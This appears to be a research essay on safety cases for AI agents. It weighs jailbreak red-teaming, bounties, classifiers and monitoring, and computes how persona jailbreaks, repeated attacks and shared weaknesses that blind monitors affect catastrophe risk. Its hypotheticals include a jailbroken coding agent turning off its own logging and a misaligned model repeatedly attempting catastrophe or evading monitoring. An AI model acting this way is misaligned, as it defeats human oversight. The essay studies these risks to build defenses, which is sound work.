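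*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a hypothetical case in which a developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of risk by helping novices cause large-scale harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer writes harmful requests that represent the route to harm, then pays a red team to get the assistant to answer them. The red teamers are more skilled than the novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums when they succeed. Each red teamer's results form a curve relating the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests answered.

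The developer then has to work out whether that much effort would stop people. In the paper's model, the expected yearly harm is:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards change only *p*(*t*). Someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to get *r* answers from an unprotected model. With safeguards, they need *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent on jailbreaking, and many will give up before then. The risk the assistant adds is this risk minus the risk if nobody had released the assistant.

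Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is useful because it converts red-team hours into a change in risk, and a developer would have to make the same conversion for persona resistance.

Testing continues after release because a larger group may find a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests) and share it with novices. The hypothetical developer allows itself a month to respond. In an example simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the simulation's parameters.

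Anthropic uses similar evidence to assess chemical and biological weapons risk in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and its bounty program had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. It also pays outside firms to search for jailbreaks for sale. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against its classifiers in that period, but bounty participants and outside testers reported jailbreaks privately. The company had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

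Most of this progress comes from the classifiers that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's method had reached zero universal jailbreaks for the first time.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9, 2026. By June 30, three weeks later, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. That figure covers one technique and is little evidence of how well the safeguards would block the next one. Anthropic itself thinks it is "probably impossible" to make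 any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

### What carries over to loss of control

The methods used to test jailbreak resistance apply to loss-of-control safety cases better than the results do. A developer could pay people to try to change its coding agent's character, record how long they took, and keep a bounty open after release. It would have to replace the list of harmful requests with situations in which the agent could weaken oversight, and judge each attempt by what the agent did rather than by how useful its answer was.

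Misuse results carry over poorly to loss of control because they mostly concern classifiers. In its February report, Anthropic says that many publicly known universal jailbreaks can get past the refusals of most current models without such classifiers. A company can therefore have excellent misuse results for a model whose own character is easily overridden. Anthropic's weapons classifiers would not flag an agent turning off its logging.

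Cybersecurity classifiers come somewhat closer. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes log tampering and sabotage of data, but has no category for hostility to oversight. Anthropic also says the classifiers should allow general IT and cloud administration. If the coding agent changes a logging setting on a training job, a classifier could reasonably label the change as either log tampering or general administration.

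The same mismatch appears in Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. If an attacker gains no capability, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Suppose an employee persuades the coding agent to become a character who hates being watched, and the agent disables its own logging. The employee has gained no hacking capability beyond existing tools, so this jailbreak would probably score CJS-0. The scale is designed for cyber misuse, so a developer can't reuse its scores to measure loss-of-control risk.

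Misuse cases can also tolerate short failures. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a biological weapon, so it worries less about jailbreaks that work only briefly. It had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. That much exposure may be acceptable when the harm takes months, but the coding agent needs only seconds to turn off logging.

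Both sources acknowledge the limits of this reasoning. Anthropic says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short interactions gave attackers substantial help. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

The developer also has to show that its assistant behaves in use as it did in testing. The developer dismisses rare misalignment partly because the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm by itself, and partly because misalignment is unlikely to coincide with attempts to jailbreak the assistant for this particular kind of harm. Neither reason applies to the coding agent, because it has its own permissions and a persona jailbreak itself causes the misalignment.

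Even good evidence applies only where the safeguard is running, and bounty hunting against a classifier does not reveal where the classifier is missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off because Anthropic had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it changed its February rating from very low to low and said that other unknown gaps were now more likely.

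### A calculation for ordinary use

The effect of resistance depends on what a persona failure leads to. The inputs in the following calculation are illustrative and are not estimates for a real system. Suppose nobody is attacking the coding agent.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Runs of the agent (*N*) | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a run has a persona failure (*q*) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that a failure leads to catastrophe if nothing stops it (*h*) | 1% |
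| Chance that the monitoring misses a failure (*m*) | 5% |

The expected number of catastrophes is the product:

N × q × h × m = 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005

In a million runs, the agent has ten persona failures, and monitoring misses an average of 0.5 of them. If one in 100 missed failures leads to catastrophe, the developer should expect 0.005 catastrophes per million runs, or one per 200 million runs. If training makes persona failures ten times rarer, the expected number falls to 0.0005 per million runs, or one per 2 billion.

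In this calculation, resistance earns full credit. It plays the same role as the probability of occurrence in Anthropic's factoring of misalignment risk, and a tenfold gain in resistance reduces risk tenfold. But a tenfold gain in monitoring or access limits would reduce risk just as much, and could also help with failures unrelated to personas. If the million runs take a year, even the improved figure is 5,000 times the yearly limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues' sketch used as its objective.

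The inputs also differ in how easily a developer could support them. With no failures in *n* representative runs, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. It would need about 300,000 clean runs to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, and about three million to support the improved rate, which is three times as many runs as in the deployment itself. To support a 5 percent miss rate, it would need the monitoring to catch all of about 60 hostile test runs. Testers can produce hostile runs on purpose, so evidence about monitoring is much easier to gather, provided that the staged runs resemble real ones.

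Nobody can measure *h* by letting failures run to a catastrophe, so the developer has to argue for a value based on what the agent can access. Experts could easily disagree about that value by a factor of ten, which would matter as much as the whole gain in resistance.

### When an attacker chooses the input

An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random from ordinary work. Suppose an outsider tries different planted texts against the agent, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of changing its character. That is close to the rate at which injections of any kind succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding test. If each try has success rate *s* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is:

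1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Success per try | Number of tries | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

Tenfold better resistance helps a lot against an attacker who stops at 1,000 tries, but an attacker who makes ten times as many tries cancels the gain. The improvement raises the attacker's costs, and its value depends on how much each try costs.

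For novices in a misuse case, jailbreaking mostly takes time, and many give up. Anthropic likewise gives a jailbreak a low score for ease of weaponization if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. That makes sense when a person does the retrying, but an attacker who automates it might hardly notice the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 tries.

Failed tries can also give an attacker away. Suppose each one carries a 1 percent chance that the company notices and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker with a 0.5 percent success rate per try then has about a 33 percent chance of getting through before being shut out. If the success rate is 0.05 percent, that chance falls to about 5 percent, however many tries the attacker is willing to make. Resistance recovers most of its value because the attacker can no longer make up for it with persistence. This would be a good reason to give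 resistance some credit, but only if the company can see the failed tries, which it can't do if the attacker practises on a copy of the model outside its view.

The table assumes that tries are independent, which could make it too pessimistic or too optimistic. Successes in Anthropic's tests clustered in a few weak scenarios, so a thousand tries against a well-defended task might all fail. But an attacker can look for a weak scenario and reuse a text that has worked. After that, the damage depends mainly on how long the company takes to find and remove the text.

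### When the same input affects the monitor

The calculation has so far treated the agent's failure and the monitor's failure as independent, which they may not be if both read the same planted text. Suppose half of the successful inputs also blind the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and 5 percent of the rest:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 5% = 52.5%

With five successful inputs, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from each, and a 5 percent miss rate, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.0025. If a shared weakness raises the miss rate to 52.5 percent, the expected number rises to about 0.026. If the developer then makes the agent ten times more resistant and the attacker makes no extra tries, the number falls to about 0.0026, so the added resistance only offsets the shared weakness.

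One half is only an illustrative figure, but a much smaller overlap still matters. If one in 20 successful inputs blinds the monitor, the miss rate nearly doubles, to 9.75 percent.

Gaps in coverage also raise the miss rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company has extended its offline monitoring to "most" other internal uses of its frontier agents. If monitoring covered 90 percent of runs and missed 5 percent of failures in those runs, the overall miss rate would be 14.5 percent. A developer has to know what its tests covered, too. Three days after publishing its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The miss rate for one component could be higher or lower than the rate for the full system.

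### What one catch is worth

Control measures work differently against a model with a stable hostile goal than against a series of installed personas. Suppose that a coherently misaligned model tries to cause a catastrophe again and again, and that the developer stops every copy as soon as it catches one attempt. Using the same illustrative numbers, each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- The monitoring catches it (95 percent), and the developer stops the model.
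- The monitoring misses it, and it causes a catastrophe (5% × 1% = 0.05 percent).
- The monitoring misses it, but it fails anyway (4.95 percent), and the model tries again.

The chance of a catastrophe before the first catch is:

0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.95) ≈ 0.05%

This remains true even if the model would have made a million attempts, because the developer almost always catches one of the first few.

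Now suppose that different people install hostile personas in separate sessions. If the developer catches one employee's rebellious character and ends that session, the next employee, or a text that someone else has planted, can still install another. Each installed persona adds its own 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe, so the total chance is about 0.5 percent with ten personas, 5 percent with 100, and 39 percent with 1,000. A threat that is weaker in any single instance can therefore become the larger one if it happens often enough, and persona resistance makes it happen less often. Reducing the number of attempts matters much less for the coherently misaligned model, because catching it once protects the developer from its later attempts.

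A single planted text falls between these cases. If investigators trace the first hijacked session back to the text and remove it, they protect every later session from it, but if they only end the session, the next agent reads the same text. To trace the text, they need a record of what the agent read.

The low figure for the coherent model also depends on the monitoring having an independent chance to catch each attempt. If there is instead a 5 percent chance that the monitoring can never recognize this model's behavior, then in that case more attempts don't make detection any likelier, and the overall risk approaches 5 percent as the model keeps trying, about 100 times the low figure. A model that knew how its monitoring worked might be able to evade it every time, which is why Anthropic's claim that its models have no strong covert capabilities matters so much.

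Anthropic argues that it would catch repeated attempts. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the August *Risk Report*, the company applies this argument only to reversible threats from internal use and argues separately about irreversible ones. This restriction matters for the coding agent because catching a second attempt would be too late if the first successful action were irreversible.

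A developer could also limit risk without estimating persona resistance, by capping the number of failures the monitoring catches. With these inputs, each catch comes with an expected 0.0005/0.95, or about 0.0005, catastrophes from failures the monitoring missed. A developer willing to accept a total of 0.005 expected catastrophes could stop using the agent after nine catches and investigate. The number of catches would reflect how often the agent was failing, whatever the cause. But this works only if the monitoring keeps detecting failures. If some inputs prevented that, the count would stop rising when the risk was highest.

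### Whether anyone could defend the inputs

A calculation like this can look more rigorous than it is. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine frontier AI safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases but left out many of the methods that made them useful in other industries. They criticize the misuse example by Clymer and colleagues, among other works.

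Feakins and colleagues complain in part that these safety cases identify hazards unclearly and inconsistently. In the standard they cite, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. By these definitions, the coding agent's willingness to give up its character is a hazard, and the agent turning off logging on a training job is a hazardous event. The term "persona jailbreak" covers both, as well as a chatbot writing an insulting poem. A developer that reported one failure rate for all of these would not know what to enter for *q*. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, which would let the developer track each hazard and who has to deal with it.

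They also object to arguing that a system is safe because nobody has found a problem with it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests are only part of the evidence. A company that reports thousands of red-team hours without a successful persona jailbreak still has to explain why training should have produced a stable character and why the testers' inputs represent what the agent will meet. In one published AI safety case, Feakins and colleagues found a claim that rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

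Their criticism doesn't mean that a developer should ignore partial improvements. They describe training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced measured scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They treat the remainder as residual risk, the risk left after the developer has done what it can, which someone responsible for the system must then decide whether to accept. Persona resistance could be treated the same way. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a developer should improve resistance unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, even if the improvement earns no credit in its safety case.

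On independence, Feakins and colleagues note that none of the AI safety-case work they cite has undergone formal peer review, probably because the field moves so quickly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows why review matters. Its reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case. They found that the evaluations only weakly confirmed the case's claims, because the tests observed behavior on specific tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked dangerous internal capabilities. Persona tests have a similar gap, because they observe behavior only on inputs that testers tried, while the claim concerns inputs that nobody has tried yet.

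METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one of Anthropic's capability judgments, and therefore its risk judgment, depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Bug bounties are more independent, since outsiders do the searching and gain from success. But the company still decides what they search for. In the bounty described in Anthropic's February report, participants attack eight biological questions, and Anthropic uses automated grading to determine whether they have succeeded. A bounty for persona failures would need outsiders to help choose the situations too.

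The critique by Feakins and colleagues has its own weak points. They point out that most AI safety cases are qualitative, but they accept qualitative arguments and admit that many of the quantitative methods from their own field may not work on AI models. A guessed value of 1 percent for *h* is no more rigorous than the word "unlikely". The misuse example also addresses some of their objections, since its developer models the risk quantitatively and keeps testing throughout deployment. But it includes little about how the developer designed and trained the model, a weakness they identify in AI safety cases generally.

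### Three rules for giving credit

The developer could count all of its evidence of persona resistance, none of it, or only the evidence about unprompted drift, and would have to prove something different in each case.

| Rule | What the developer has to prove | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | Failure rates for drift and attacks, how many tries attackers will make, and that monitors don't share the agent's weaknesses | Attackers try more often or find new inputs, and the measured rate stops applying |
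| No credit | That access limits and monitoring keep the risk acceptable even when the agent is hostile | The estimate for the safeguards is wrong, with nothing in the argument to compensate |
| Credit only against drift | A drift rate from representative long sessions, and safeguards that are sufficient against every installed persona | The test sessions differ from real ones, or an attacker causes what looks like drift |

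An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the rules' results differ. Suppose the agent has a million ordinary runs, with drift in 1 of every 100,000, and attackers make 1,000 tries with a measured success rate of 0.05 percent. As before, the chance of catastrophe if a failure is not stopped is 1 percent, and the miss rate is 5 percent.

Under full credit, the developer expects ten failures from drift and half a failure from attacks, which gives about 0.005 expected catastrophes. If attackers then make 10,000 tries and half of their successful inputs blind the monitor, the correct figure is about 0.031, about six times as high. The developer would have measured resistance correctly but misjudged the attackers.

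If the developer gives credit only against drift, it keeps the ten failures from drift but assumes that all 1,000 attacks succeed. The expected number of catastrophes is then about 0.5, which is too high to accept. To return to 0.005, the developer would have to make an unstopped failure about 100 times less likely to cause a catastrophe, cut the share of failures that monitoring misses by the same factor, or combine the two. It could also reduce the number of people and documents that can influence the agent. If only five attacks were possible, the expected number would be 0.0075 without any other change.

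If robustness evidence earns no credit, the developer can't assume that the million ordinary runs are safe either. Multiplying them by the risk per hostile run would give 500 expected catastrophes, but that number is misleading because monitoring would catch one of the first hostile runs and the developer would stop the rest. The harder case is a smaller number of hostile runs with separate causes, because catching one doesn't reveal the others. The developer would need safeguards strong enough for however many such runs there might be, but couldn't use the agent's record to estimate that number.

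Giving no credit has the advantage that a new jailbreak can't invalidate the argument about the agent, though it may still invalidate the argument about a monitor. But the rule could bias the estimates of the other inputs. A company that wants to release a model and isn't allowed to cite the model's good character has a reason to be optimistic about the access limits and the monitoring.

Claiming credit against drift alone avoids much of this trouble, because the developer can set aside nearly all ordinary work and concentrate on the runs that an attacker could reach. But drift and attacks aren't fully separate. Lu and colleagues found that a model slightly outside its assistant persona takes on other characters more readily. An attacker could also draw the agent into a long, strange conversation that looks like drift except that someone intended it. The developer would then need records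 of what the agent had read and who had written it to tell which failures belong in the drift rate.
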